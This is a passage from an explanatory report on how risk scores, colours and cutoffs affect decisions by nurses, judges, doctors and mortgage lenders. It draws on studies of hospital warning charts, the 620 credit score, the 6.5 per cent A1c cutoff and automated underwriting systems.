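*Observation chart design features affect the detection of patient deterioration* (Christofidis, Hill and colleagues, 2016) tested 205 people who had never used a hospital chart. Each saw 64 charts of real patient data, half of them with one abnormal reading, and had to click on that reading or, if there was none, on a button marked "normal". Some charts had a colour-based scoring system built into the graphs, while others had a separate scoring table. Half the participants saw the patients' warning scores on the charts, and the rest saw the letter U, for "unrecorded", in place of the scores.

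Christofidis's 2015 thesis, *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach*, includes the experiment and reports the results for the 188 people in the final analysis.

| Design feature | Time saved, scores missing | Time saved, scores shown | Reduction in error rate, scores missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-based scoring on the graphs, instead of a separate table | 3.94 seconds | 0.69 seconds | 2.2 percentage points |
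| Dots on a graph, instead of written numbers | 2.24 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 2.6 percentage points |
| Rows for the scores grouped together, instead of apart | 0.62 seconds | −0.59 seconds | Not significant |

Colour saved the most time, but plotting dots reduced errors about as much as colour did. When the scores were already on the chart, none of the features significantly changed the error rate. Colour may therefore matter most when a nurse has taken the readings but not yet scored them, and less in hospitals where a computer calculates the total.

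The experiment doesn't isolate colour, because the coloured charts also placed the scoring system on the graphs. People with the other charts had to consult a table, and looking back and forth probably took up some of the 3.94 seconds. A third version, with the same scoring ranges on the graphs but no colour, would have separated the two effects. The task also ended when the participant clicked, so it can't show whether a nurse who spotted the problem would have called anyone.

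The use of novices is a smaller worry. *Supporting the detection of patient deterioration* (Preece, Hill and colleagues, 2012) tested 45 doctors and nurses and 46 novices on six charts. Christofidis reports that both groups were fastest and most accurate with the charts designed on human-factors principles, which take account of how people see and make mistakes. In a later experiment, clinicians made up to 5.4 times as many errors with the worst chart as with those charts, even though they had used one like the worst chart at work. But the six charts differed in many ways besides colour.

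Colour helps only people who can distinguish the colours. The original NEWS chart used red, amber and green, which staff with red-green colour blindness can confuse. The Royal College of Physicians replaced them with softer tones that University College London Hospitals had used for more than a year. The chart also prints the points, so staff do not have to rely on colour. The College reports that the new colours worked well at those hospitals but gives no error rates. Staff approval alone would not show that the colours work, because Christofidis found that people can prefer a chart with blood pressure and heart rate on the same graph even though it makes them slower and less accurate.

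### What happened after the alert

Bailey and colleagues (2013) tested computer-generated warnings in a randomised trial of 19,116 patients on the general wards of one American hospital between 2007 and 2011. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* reports that the alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, meaning they rarely went off for patients who would avoid both. But among patients who reached the alert threshold, immediately alerting the nurse manager did not change the share who died or went to intensive care.

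Inaccurate alerts therefore don't explain the result. The nurse manager may not have been able to bring a doctor or an effective treatment to the bedside in time. Or staff may already have known these patients were very ill, in which case the alert matched their judgment and made no difference.

Evans and colleagues (2015) had more encouraging results on one of two wards. Their system checked patients every five minutes and sent alerts to a pager. On the ward with older and sicker patients, emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care rose after the system began, and deaths fell. There were no differences on the other ward. The study compared 6,289 patients from before and after the change without randomising them, so something else may have reduced deaths on the first ward.

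Other researchers have changed who receives the alert. Kollef and colleagues (2014) sent it to a rapid response team, and Escobar and colleagues (2020) sent it to nurses working remotely. Both studies compared different responses to a prediction and did not test the effect of colour.

The evidence of benefit is no better in poorer countries. *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* found five studies that compared deaths with and without a warning score, and none found a significant difference. Of the three that also measured length of hospital stay, two reported shorter stays with a score, in one case a median of 15 days compared with 23, and the third found no significant difference.

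### Can the effect of colour be separated from the response?

None of these ward studies separates the effect of colour from that of the response protocol. In a Cape Town trial, *Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards*, three surgical wards received a new scored chart and a linked training programme, while three others kept the standard chart and had no training, so any difference could come from the scoring, the layout or the training. Christofidis cites clinical studies that linked the chart designed on human-factors principles to a 45 per cent fall in cardiac arrests, but that chart also included instructions on when to call for help.

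Gallo and colleagues (2024) made their estimate at the alert cutoff. It has a similar limitation, because the alert and the response to it both begin there.

In 2012, a single red reading required the same level of alert as a total score of 5. The Royal College of Physicians weakened that response in the 2017 update, NEWS2, because one extreme reading predicted harm less reliably than the total did. The College also changed the chart's colours in that update, so hospitals could not see what happened when the instruction changed but the red stayed the same. A direct test would give some wards the coloured NEWS2 chart and others a grey copy, with the same response table for both.

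Instructions on a chart don't guarantee a response either. A hospital trust in Birmingham used a chart with amber and red zones that explained what to do when readings fell in them. Connelly (2015), in *The efficacy of the current adult observation chart*, reports that earlier audits had found that staff weren't following it accurately. Those audits covered patients who ended up in intensive care, so they may have understated compliance across the wards as a whole.

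### Too many alerts

Staff may begin to ignore alerts if many of them concern patients who turn out to be fine, a problem known as alert fatigue. According to the Royal College of Physicians, about 20 per cent of sets of observations in a typical large UK hospital may reach 5 points, and about 10 per cent may reach 7. The share of patients who reach these scores is probably smaller, because nurses check the sickest patients most often. One patient checked every hour produces 24 sets a day, the same number as 12 patients checked every 12 hours produce together.

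The College believes experience has eased early fears about workload, though it asks for more research. NIHR's *Early warning scores used in hospitals must be based on sound science*, however, warns that rigid protocols built on poorly researched scores could create extra work and take staff away from the patients who need them most. A cutoff that catches more deteriorating patients can therefore still do harm if the extra visits delay other patients' care.

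### False reassurance from a low score

A green or pale chart might also make staff less watchful, though a low score doesn't rule out serious danger. In the sepsis figures, 5.5 per cent of patients with a first score of 0 to 4 died within 30 days. Some of them may have died despite prompt care, so the figure doesn't show how many deaths were caused by false reassurance.

Vital signs can also make a patient seem less ill than they are. NICE notes that beta-blockers can affect heart rate, that older people with an infection may not develop a fast pulse, and that some oximeters, which measure oxygen saturation, read too high in people with dark skin. If the invented woman's true saturation were 93 per cent, she would have 7 points and be at high risk, but an oximeter reading of 96 per cent would lower her score to 5, which the guideline classes as moderate risk.

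For this reason, NICE's *Evaluating risk of severe illness or death in acute healthcare settings* tells clinicians to ask about other causes for concern even when the score is 0. Mottled skin or a rash that doesn't fade under pressure can justify a higher risk level. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how often a reassuring colour leads staff to overlook such signs. The new NEWS2 colours leave out green because of colour blindness, not because of evidence that green made staff complacent.

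### Staff who escalate on worry alone

Nurses sometimes notice deterioration before the vital signs change. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service* describes a service that counted a ward nurse's worry as a sign that a patient was at risk. It cites a review of the causes of nurses' worry, which include agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness and a conviction, without a clear reason, that something is wrong. NEWS2 gives no points for any of these unless they also affect a vital sign or the patient's mental state.

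*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* describes how nurses using paper charts could show they were worried by circling a reading in red or putting coloured paper at the front. Nurses still write comments in electronic records, but colleagues rarely read them. The paper describes CONCERN, a system that looks for patterns in nurses' record-keeping that suggest they are worried, and warns the whole team by displaying a coloured risk level.

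*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* outlined a year-long, two-site trial that would randomise groups of patients instead of individuals. Its outcomes included deaths in hospital, cardiac arrests, length of stay and unplanned transfers to intensive care. Because CONCERN gives doctors new information as well as a colour, the trial can't show whether they would respond differently if the same information were shown as a number.

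The value of the warning may also depend on who sees it. A doctor who hasn't read the nurse's notes learns something from it. But the nurse who wrote them might take a red level as independent confirmation of their own worry, even though that worry helped to produce it. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment similarly double-counted evidence they shared with the AI.

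## What happens to decisions at a score cutoff?

Decisions often jump at a cutoff, even though the people just below it are nearly identical to the people just above. American mortgage lenders have screened applicants with a credit score of 619 more carefully than applicants with 620, and doctors are more likely to diagnose diabetes when a blood test reads 6.5 per cent than when it reads 6.4. These lenders and doctors could see the exact number, so showing a number doesn't prevent a jump when different rules apply on either side of the cutoff.

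### What a jump shows

Suppose that amber begins at 15 per cent in an invented court, and that judges detain defendants at the following rates.

| Estimated risk | Colour | Share detained |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Green | 17% |
| 13% | Green | 18% |
| 14% | Green | 19% |
| 15% | Amber | 29% |
| 16% | Amber | 30% |
| 17% | Amber | 31% |

The detention rate rises by one percentage point for each extra point of risk, except between 14 and 15 per cent risk, where it rises by ten. If the trend among green defendants continued, judges would detain 20 per cent of defendants at 15 per cent risk. They detain 29 per cent, so crossing the cutoff adds nine points. Comparing all the green defendants with all the amber ones would show a 12-point difference, but three of those points come from the amber group's higher risk.

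Risk hardly changes at the cutoff, so it can't explain the nine-point jump. A jump alone doesn't show that judges are irrational, because a judge who knew every defendant's exact risk and detained everyone above 20 per cent would also produce one at 20 per cent, even without colours on the screen. But judges have different thresholds, so across a whole court their separate jumps should combine into a gradual rise. A large jump exactly where the designers put the cutoff suggests that judges are responding to the colour, or to a rule they all associate with it.

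### How a jump can mislead

A jump can appear even when the colour has no effect, if someone changes scores to move defendants across the cutoff. Suppose judges ignore the colour and would detain 20 of the 100 defendants just below the cutoff and 20 of the 100 just above. Court officers then add a point to the scores of 10 defendants who worry them, moving them from green to amber. Judges hear the same worrying facts and detain eight of the ten, as they would have done without the extra point. Judges now detain 12 of the 90 defendants left below the cutoff (13 per cent) and 28 of the 110 above it (25 per cent). The officers' changes created the whole 12-percentage-point jump. Uneven numbers on the two sides, here 90 and 110, can be a sign of such changes, so researchers check whether cases bunch on one side.

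Another problem is that several things may change at the same cutoff. In Kentucky, both the risk level and the recommendation changed there, and on hospital wards, both the alert and the response to it did.

The estimate also applies only to people near the cutoff. Virginia's low-risk cutoff can't show how judges would treat the riskiest offenders without a score. Cowgill's working paper on COMPAS has the same limit because it examines the boundaries between the tool's risk categories. On the COMPAS scale for missed court dates, moving from the fourth decile to the fifth changes the label from "low" to "medium", while moving from the fifth to the sixth keeps it at "medium". If judges also see the decile, their decisions would have to change more at the first step than at the second to suggest that the label has an effect.

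*Algorithms in Judges' Hands* instead studies COMPAS using more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, began using it. A before-and-after study can include defendants at every score, but a new law or a change in the kinds of cases reaching court could affect its results. Comparing defendants just above and below a cutoff largely avoids that problem because both groups go through the same courts at the same time.

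### The 620 credit score

A FICO score summarises a person's credit history in a three-digit number, with higher scores meaning a lower risk of default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American lenders treated 620 as a cutoff. Keys and colleagues (2010) used this cutoff to study securitization, in which lenders sell loans to be bundled into investments. They argued that buyers were much more willing to take loans from borrowers above 620, so lenders had less reason to check those borrowers carefully (summarised in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Among securitized loans, borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, despite their slightly better scores. Keys and colleagues took this as strong evidence that securitization had made lenders careless.

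Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, explain the same jump differently. They trace the cutoff to underwriting guidelines, the instructions lenders use to assess applicants. An earlier version of the paper names Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, as the source. Bubb and Kaufman assume that each careful check has a fixed cost, so following such a cutoff would make sense even for a lender that planned to keep every loan.

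For example, suppose a careful check costs $300, detects half of the applicants who would default, and saves $20,000 each time it does. For an applicant whose chance of default is *p*, the check is worthwhile if

0.5 × *p* × $20,000 > $300, or *p* > 3 per cent.

If applicants with a score of 620 have a 3 per cent chance of default, the lender should check everyone below 620 and nobody above. Just above the cutoff, 3 per cent of borrowers default. Just below it, checks lead the lender to turn away half of the applicants who would have defaulted, so only about 1.5 per cent of borrowers default. Applicants on both sides of the cutoff were equally risky, so the difference in default rates comes from the checks.

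Both accounts predict a jump in defaults at 620, but only the account from Keys and colleagues depends on loans becoming easier to sell there. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, Bubb and Kaufman found that the number of mortgages rose sharply at 620 but the share that lenders securitized did not. They also found that lenders changed their screening at cutoffs where the chance of securitization stayed the same. These findings are a persuasive objection to using the jump in defaults as evidence against securitization. Securitization could still be to blame, though, because it could have made lenders less careful at every score without causing a jump at any of them.

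Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) has since removed the 620 minimum for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter, the company's automated underwriting system, starting with new applications from 16 November 2025. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025), a "minimum credit risk standard" based on the system's own analysis replaced it. Decisions could therefore still change sharply at a cutoff, but on a scale that borrowers and outside researchers can't see. Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* reports that Bill Pulte, the federal housing director, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting".

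Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026), dated 4 November, still sets the old minimum score of 620 for fixed-rate loans that a person underwrites, and 640 for adjustable-rate ones. Credit scores also still affect the fees on a loan.

Freddie Mac made a similar change before Fannie Mae did, according to *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (Sichelman, 2025). *Freddie Mac Guidelines* sets no minimum score for a mortgage that the company's automated system rates "Accept". In March 2026, Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2026-3* (2026) also dropped a minimum score of 720 for second homes and investment properties when the borrowers would have seven to ten financed properties. Fannie Mae had removed the same rule in November 2025.

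Lenders can still set their own cutoffs. For its Freddie Mac loans, Forward Lending (2026) requires a score of at least 550, or 600 if the loan exceeds 80 per cent of the property's value. An applicant with a score of 599 who wants to borrow 85 per cent of the value is therefore in much the same position as an applicant with 619 used to be.

### The diabetes cutoff

Doctors usually diagnose type 2 diabetes with a blood test called A1c, which reflects a patient's average blood sugar over about three months. American guidelines set the cutoff at 6.5 per cent. An international committee recommended that figure in 2009 because a form of eye damage became noticeably more common at and above that level. The committee warned that the cutoff was not an absolute dividing line and that the risk did not begin at any specific level.

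*What Difference Does a Diagnosis Make?* (Alalouf, Miller and Wherry, 2021) used records from a large American insurer to follow about 142,500 patients with no earlier diagnosis. Patients at the cutoff were 10.8 percentage points more likely to be diagnosed within a year than those just below it. Some patients below the cutoff were diagnosed and many above it were not, so doctors did not follow the rule mechanically.

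Crossing the cutoff raised spending on recommended diabetes care by an average of $208 in the first year. Alalouf and colleagues divided this increase by the share of patients whose diagnosis depended on the cutoff, a minority, and got $1,097 per extra diagnosis. That figure implies a share of about 19 per cent rather than 10.8 per cent because they used a different range of patients around the cutoff for each outcome. If insurance claims missed some diagnoses, the true cost per extra diagnosis would be lower.

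The extra spending continued for six years, even though many of the patients just below the line were later diagnosed too. The two groups differed much less in health than in spending. A diagnosis lowered A1c by about 0.34 percentage points in the first year, but the improvement did not last. Alalouf and colleagues found no improvement in weight, blood pressure, cholesterol or mortality. Some of these estimates are imprecise, and six years may be too short to see the benefit of finding complications early.

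The comparison looks sound. Laboratories send results directly to the insurer, and the readings don't bunch on either side of 6.5. Patients just above the line had spent slightly less on medical care the year before, but adjusting for that hardly changed the results. The weight and blood pressure results are less reliable because they come from a separate group of patients in Los Angeles, where those above the cutoff differed from those below it before the test.

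The result holds only near the cutoff, so it is no reason to withhold treatment from someone with a reading of 9. But it matters more than such results usually do, because so many patients are near the cutoff. More than a quarter of those whose first test was in the diabetes range had a reading of 6.5 or 6.6. Alalouf and colleagues estimate that lowering the cutoff to 6.4 would add at least $2.4 billion a year to American spending on diabetes, and that raising it to 6.6 would save about $1.8 billion.

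Similar cutoffs have had different effects in other countries. In Japan, Iizuka and others (2021) found slightly more care above the cutoff for pre-diabetes but no increase above the cutoff for diabetes. In Korea, Kim and others (2019) found that people just inside a "high risk" category were more likely to take diabetes drugs and lost some weight at first, while a "medium risk" category had no effect.

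### The 1,500-gram line

Doctors classify babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight. Lighter babies are generally more likely to die, but *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, by Almond, Doyle and colleagues, found that American babies just below the cutoff were less likely to die in their first year than babies just above it. The likely reason is that the lighter babies got more care. Their hospital costs were about $4,000 higher, against an average of $40,000 just above the cutoff. At the paper's estimate of about $550,000 per life saved, in 2006 dollars, the extra spending implies about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 babies.

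Barreca and colleagues challenged the comparison. Recorded weights pile up at round numbers such as 1,500 grams, which counts as above the line. If hospitals that round weights also give poorer care or treat sicker babies, the heavier babies would have worse outcomes even if the classification had no effect. The original researchers replied that the benefit shrinks when they leave out babies right at the line, but remains large. They found the benefit mainly in lower-quality hospitals, where leaving out those babies made little difference. The classification therefore probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than first estimated.

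People just inside the category at the 6.5 per cent cutoff received more care but had little measurable benefit from it. Babies just above the 1,500-gram cutoff, by contrast, seem to have missed care that would have helped them, which is an argument for extending that care to heavier babies.

### When a jump is worth having

Some jumps are unavoidable. If a programme has 150 places, the person ranked 151st will miss out, however similar they are to the person ranked 150th. A simple rule can also save more than it costs, as in the example of the $300 check, or let staff act quickly in an emergency. A fixed cutoff gives two people with the same score the same result whoever handles their case, whereas the Utrecht anaesthetists had very different thresholds for treating the same risk.

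A jump in detentions at a cutoff does harm when the cutoff is in the wrong place. Suppose, as before, that a needless detention counts as a loss of 1 unit and a release that goes wrong as a loss of 4, so the decision threshold is 20 per cent. At the amber cutoff of 15 per cent risk, detention has an expected loss of 0.85 and release 0.60, so each of the nine extra detentions per 100 defendants adds 0.25 units of expected loss. If amber began at 20 per cent, both decisions would have an expected loss of 0.80, and the same jump would add nothing. If it began at 10 per cent, each extra detention would add 0.50.

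### Ways to soften a cutoff

Finer categories would replace one large jump with several small ones. If three boundaries each changed the detention rate by three points, instead of one boundary changing it by nine, a tiny difference in risk would matter less to any one defendant. But more defendants would be close to a boundary. Finer categories also don't help if the court still attaches its recommendation to only one category.

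Designers could also show how far a case is from the cutoff, with a display such as "amber, 0.2 points above the line". This might help a judge who would otherwise see only the colour, but it seems unlikely to be enough where a rule or an official diagnosis depends on the cutoff. Doctors who read 6.4 on a laboratory report already know that the patient is 0.1 points below the cutoff, and lenders already know that 619 is one point below 620.

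A review zone is a range around the cutoff in which a case gets a second look before anyone decides. American diabetes guidelines recommend repeating the test after three to six months if the result is close to the cutoff. Since 2011, they have also required two results of 6.5 or more for a diagnosis unless the patient's blood sugar is unmistakably high.

Requiring two readings of 6.5 or more, instead of one, reduces the chance of wrongly placing a patient above the cutoff but increases the chance of missing one who meets it. Suppose each reading is equally likely to be correct, 0.1 too low or 0.1 too high. A patient whose true level is 6.4 has a one in three chance of reaching 6.5 on one test, but only a one in nine chance of doing so on both. For a patient whose true level is 6.5, the chance of being missed rises from one in three to five in nine. Whether the second test is worthwhile depends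 on which error is worse.

A review zone also has edges, but a case that falls just inside one is only reviewed again. Someone still has to do the review. Alalouf and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5 per cent of patients with a reading of 6.5 had another test within two weeks.

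## How far do loan officers follow automated underwriting findings?

American mortgage lenders have a strong incentive to follow an automated approval, because it reduces the risk that they will have to buy the loan back. Even so, they turn down some applicants whom the automated systems approve. Lending records can't show how much of the agreement between lenders and systems comes from lenders deferring to the systems, because both use much the same facts about the borrower. Loan officers can also influence a finding by changing the information they enter.

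The loan officer usually doesn't decide whether to approve a loan. According to Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, the officer helps the borrower apply and collects the documents, which then go to a separate underwriting team that assesses whether the loan is safe enough to make.

### One application, two systems

A hypothetical couple earns $10,000 a month. Their monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, would total $4,600, so their debt-to-income ratio would be 46 per cent. Their lender enters the application and their credit report into Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter.

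Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the factors that Desktop Underwriter (DU) uses to assess risk. Some come from the credit report, such as late payments, the share of available credit in use and recent applications for new credit. DU combines these with facts about the loan and the borrowers' finances, including the down payment, the debt-to-income ratio and the savings left after the purchase. Large savings can offset a weakness in another factor.

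The lender gets a recommendation and a list of things to verify. "Approve/Eligible" means the loan meets Fannie Mae's standards for credit risk and its other rules, so the lender can sell it to Fannie Mae after meeting the listed conditions. The lender still makes the decision. Fannie Mae's July 2025 rules, reproduced in *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, require lenders to "employ prudent underwriting judgment" and to look for damaging facts the system missed, such as a foreclosure that is in the credit report but not in the findings.

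"Refer with Caution" means the risk is too high for Fannie Mae to accept the loan as a Desktop Underwriter loan, according to Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2015). An underwriter may be able to assess the application by hand instead, but Fannie Mae then allows a debt-to-income ratio of only 36 per cent, or 45 per cent in some cases, compared with up to 50 per cent through Desktop Underwriter. At 46 per cent, the couple can't use the manual route, however reliable the underwriter thinks they are, so the automated finding determines whether Fannie Mae will buy their loan as it stands.

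Suppose the system approves the couple, but their payslips then show a lower income than they stated. Their ratio rises to 48 per cent if they earn $9,600, and to 50 per cent if they earn $9,200. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) gives examples in which the lender must resubmit the application after a rise from 46 to 50 per cent, but not after a rise from 46 to 48. The lender must also resubmit after a rise from 44 to 46, although it is no larger than the rise from 46 to 48.

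Freddie Mac's system, Loan Product Advisor, returns either "Accept" or "Caution". After a "Caution", the lender must underwrite the loan by hand before selling it to Freddie Mac, according to *Freddie Mac Guidelines*. Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* tells lenders that a "Caution" is not a rejection.

An automated recommendation can in effect be the lending decision, because lenders can set stricter rules of their own. UHM's *Freddie Mac Standard Product Summary* requires an "Accept" and does not permit manual underwriting, so an applicant who can't turn a "Caution" into an "Accept" can't get that loan from UHM. European courts have faced a similar question about whether a credit score amounts to a decision.

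### How following a finding limits liability

A lender that sells a mortgage normally promises the buyer that the borrower and the loan meet the buyer's standards. These promises are called representations and warranties. If a promise made to Fannie Mae turns out to be false, Fannie Mae can require the lender to buy back the loan or make up the loss.

An automated approval removes some of this risk. Under Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2026), a lender whose final submission receives "Approve/Eligible" does not have to promise that the borrower is creditworthy. The waiver applies only if the data are accurate and complete and the lender meets every condition in the findings. It doesn't cover the property's value or condition. A loan with a "Refer with Caution" finding gets no waiver. Freddie Mac gives comparable relief for an "Accept"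 but not for a "Caution".

A simple calculation shows how this could change a decision. Suppose that a lender earns $4,000 from making and selling a loan. Let *d* be the chance that the borrower defaults, *r* the chance that a default leads to a forced repurchase, and *L* the lender's loss if it does. Ignoring other costs, the loan is worth making if

$4,000 > *d* × *r* × *L*.

If *d* is 8 per cent, *r* is 60 per cent and *L* is $100,000, the expected loss is $4,800 and the lender should decline. With a waiver, the buyer can no longer object to the lender's judgement of the borrower, only to problems such as false data. If that lowers *r* to 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to $1,600 and the lender should approve the same borrower, even though *d* is still 8 per cent. Albright's theory about bail judges is much the same, except that here a contract provides the protection from blame.

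The waiver's terms encourage lenders to follow the system's approvals and make it riskier to lend after a "Refer with Caution", but lenders can still be stricter than the system. A lender that rejects an applicant whom the system approved gives up the profit on the loan but doesn't risk having to repurchase it.

They also change which part of the underwriter's work matters most to the lender. After an approval, the lender is protected if a debt-to-income ratio of 46 per cent proves too high, but not if the couple's income was wrong. The underwriter must still read the whole file. Under Fannie Mae's *Invalidation of Limited Waiver of Representations and Warranties* (2015), an underwriter who finds a damaging fact that the system did not consider must investigate it or set the recommendation aside, and the waiver may then no longer apply.

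Lenders can also get relief for some of the data. If Desktop Underwriter validates the couple's income from an outside report, for example, Fannie Mae won't hold the lender responsible for errors in calculating it. For self-employed borrowers, Fannie Mae offers similar relief when an approved outside tool calculates the income, but only if the lender doesn't manually override the result. As written, that condition applies even to an underwriter who thinks the tool's figure is too high and wants to lower it.

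### When lenders are stricter than the system

Bhutta and colleagues used confidential data on mortgage applications, including the automated findings. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18 per cent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. The automated systems do not use race or neighbourhood, but they were also less likely to approve Black and Hispanic applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means.

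The automated findings explained only part of the gap in denials, because lenders did not always follow them. Many lenders apply overlays, which are credit standards stricter than those in the automated systems. For example, a lender might reject everyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 45 per cent, even if the system would accept 50 per cent. Bhutta and colleagues suggest that lenders may do this because they fear having to buy loans back. If so, the waiver does not fully reassure them.

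To allow for overlays, Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with the same automated finding and similar credit scores, debts and down payments. Lenders still denied Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. Before these adjustments, the gap between Black and White applicants was at least 9 points. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s found an unexplained gap of about 8 points.

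The remaining 2 points don't measure the loan officer's own bias, because the data lacked some facts that lenders could see, such as savings. Bhutta and colleagues found that the unexplained gap was largest at the strictest lenders and close to zero at the most lenient. Loans from the strict lenders also performed better than the recorded facts would predict. Both results suggest that strict lenders were responding to real risks that the researchers couldn't observe. In the published version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) conclude that such risks explain at least part of the remaining gap.

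This is reassuring evidence about unequal treatment, but it is less useful for judging how far loan officers follow automated findings, because mortgage data don't record what a lender would have decided without one.

Officers may also affect who gets a loan before the underwriter decides. Lenders often gave unverified information or an incomplete application as the reason for the unexplained denials. Bhutta and colleagues note that some applicants may have received less help with their paperwork than others. They found no clear evidence that lenders understated the incomes of minority applicants more often, which would have made those applicants look riskier to the system.

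### Changing the finding by changing the inputs

A loan officer who dislikes a finding can change the application and resubmit it instead of overriding the finding. Often there is nothing wrong with this. The officer may have left out a borrower's second job, or the borrower may decide to borrow less.

Freddie Mac now helps lenders to do this. Since October 2024, it has included a message with some "Caution" findings about what might change them, according to *Loan Product Advisor (LPA) Feedback Message Updates* (2024). Suppose the invented couple pays off a small loan, which reduces their monthly debts to $4,500 and their ratio to 45 per cent. Freddie Mac uses these same figures in an example, where it tells the lender that documenting another $460 of monthly income, which would lower the ratio to 43 per cent, may help. In other messages, it suggests a smaller loan or more savings, such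 as an additional $75,700 in one example.

Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor FAQ* says that the messages go only to applicants who are close to meeting its standards, that lenders can choose which to act on, and that an "Accept" is not guaranteed. A borrower with $460 of real overtime pay benefits from such a message, but a dishonest officer can also learn from it how much income to invent.

Loan officers may be tempted to alter the data they enter if their pay or targets depend on how many loans they make. Slides for the car-loan study *Rise of the Machines* cite Berg and colleagues (2013) for the point that loan officers have incentives to manipulate hard information (facts that fit into a form, such as income) to get applications approved. Requiring lenders to always follow the system would not solve this problem, because officers could still alter the data it uses.

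Counting overrides would miss cases where loan officers change the system's finding by revising an application. Suppose that a system first approves 70 of 100 applications and refers 30. Officers revise some of those 30, and the system then approves ten of them. The underwriters approve all 80 and reject the other 20. Their override rate is zero, even though the officers' revisions changed the result in ten cases. An auditor who looked only at the final findings would conclude that the system had made every decision.

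Desktop Underwriter's reports are limited because each resubmission updates them with the latest information, although they also record the date and time of each submission. The system warns lenders about an unusually high number of resubmissions, which may be a sign of data manipulation, according to Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022). But the warning doesn't affect the recommendation.

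An auditor would need every version of each application, including the first and last findings. Later defaults could then help distinguish corrections from manipulation. The ten revised loans should default about as often as loans that looked equally risky from the start if officers mostly corrected mistakes, and more often if they mostly exaggerated incomes. Ten loans would be far too few for that comparison, but a large lender would have thousands.

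### Experiments with scores and discretion

Some field experiments have tested what lenders do with a score, though not in the American mortgage market. In *Tracing the Effect of Scores on Small Loan Production*, Paravisini and Schoar (2012) describe their experiment with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small firms and uses committees to decide on loans. They randomly chose which application folders would contain a credit score.

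*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports that loan committees given a score put more effort into difficult applications and resolved more of them, so they referred fewer to managers. It also reports that the scores made lending more profitable.

In another version of the experiment, the committee knew that a score was coming but had not yet seen it. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of IT*, found that output rose almost as much as when the score was available from the start. The committee can't have been deferring to a score it hadn't seen. More likely, its members worked harder because others would be able to check their judgement against it. A tool can therefore change decisions a good deal even when no one follows it.

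Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, studied firms that sell to other businesses on credit and use an outside company's model to help decide how much credit to allow. They randomly gave half of these lenders a slider on the company's platform that let them adjust the model's output.

The slider led lenders to depart from the model's recommended credit limits. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland 2021) reports larger falls in late payment and bigger orders after these departures. This suggests that the lenders had useful information that the model lacked. But only access to the slider was random. Lenders chose which customers to use it for, and that choice may partly explain those customers' later results.

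Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in *Rise of the Machines*, report a randomised experiment at a large car-loan company in which people competed with an algorithm instead of adjusting its output. Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates than human underwriting. If the second figure is a relative difference, a human default rate of 10 per cent would correspond to about 9.3 per cent for the algorithm.

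The human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones. The gap was also wider at cutoffs where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the company's. So the algorithm may have done better partly because conflicts of interest didn't affect its decisions, as well as because it predicted better.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why people improved on a model in one study and did worse than one in another. It examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses and whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, which is hard to record on a form, such as an impression of how a business is run. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

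According to slides from May 2026, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made the company's loan decisions from 2016 to 2020, an AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have made them with the AI's advice since then. Comparing these periods directly would be risky because the economy and the applicants also changed.

How much people defer may also depend on their employer's instructions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu on loan officers who received AI recommendations. Those who were encouraged to question the recommendations made more accurate and fairer decisions than those who accepted them automatically. A lender could therefore get better results from the same recommendations by changing its instructions to loan officers.

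### A bare score against a recommendation

None of these lending studies compares a score alone with a recommendation. The Colombian experiment compared having a score with having none or having to wait for it. Costello and colleagues varied how easily lenders could adjust the model's output, and the car-loan experiment compared people to a machine. Lu's experiment varied the encouragement officers received.

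To test this directly, researchers would give underwriters the same applications and the same estimated chance of default, and randomly add "Approve" or "Refer" for half of them. In the American mortgage market, the loan buyer would also have to offer both groups the same liability terms. Otherwise, underwriters might follow "Approve" because of the waiver attached to it, and researchers couldn't tell whether the word itself had any effect. They would also need to fix the inputs or keep every submission, so that officers couldn't change a recommendation without a record of it.

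## When does the law treat a score as the decision?

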